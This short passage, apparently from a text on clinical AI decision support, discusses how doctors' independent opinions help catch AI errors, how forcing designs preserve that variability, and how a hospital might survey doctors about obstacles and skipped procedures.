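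Differences between doctors also help them catch an AI's errors, but those differences shrink when the doctors all see the same advice first. Letting doctors form their own opinions on some cases preserves the differences, so a forcing design can protect variability as well as restrict it.

Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers what obstacles a system puts in their way and what is the stupidest thing it makes them do. The hospital could ask its doctors both questions after the test and again after a few months of ordinary use. If it learns that many skip the required order in emergencies, the hospital should compare their patients' results with those of patients whose doctors follow the order before deciding whether to enforce or change the rule.
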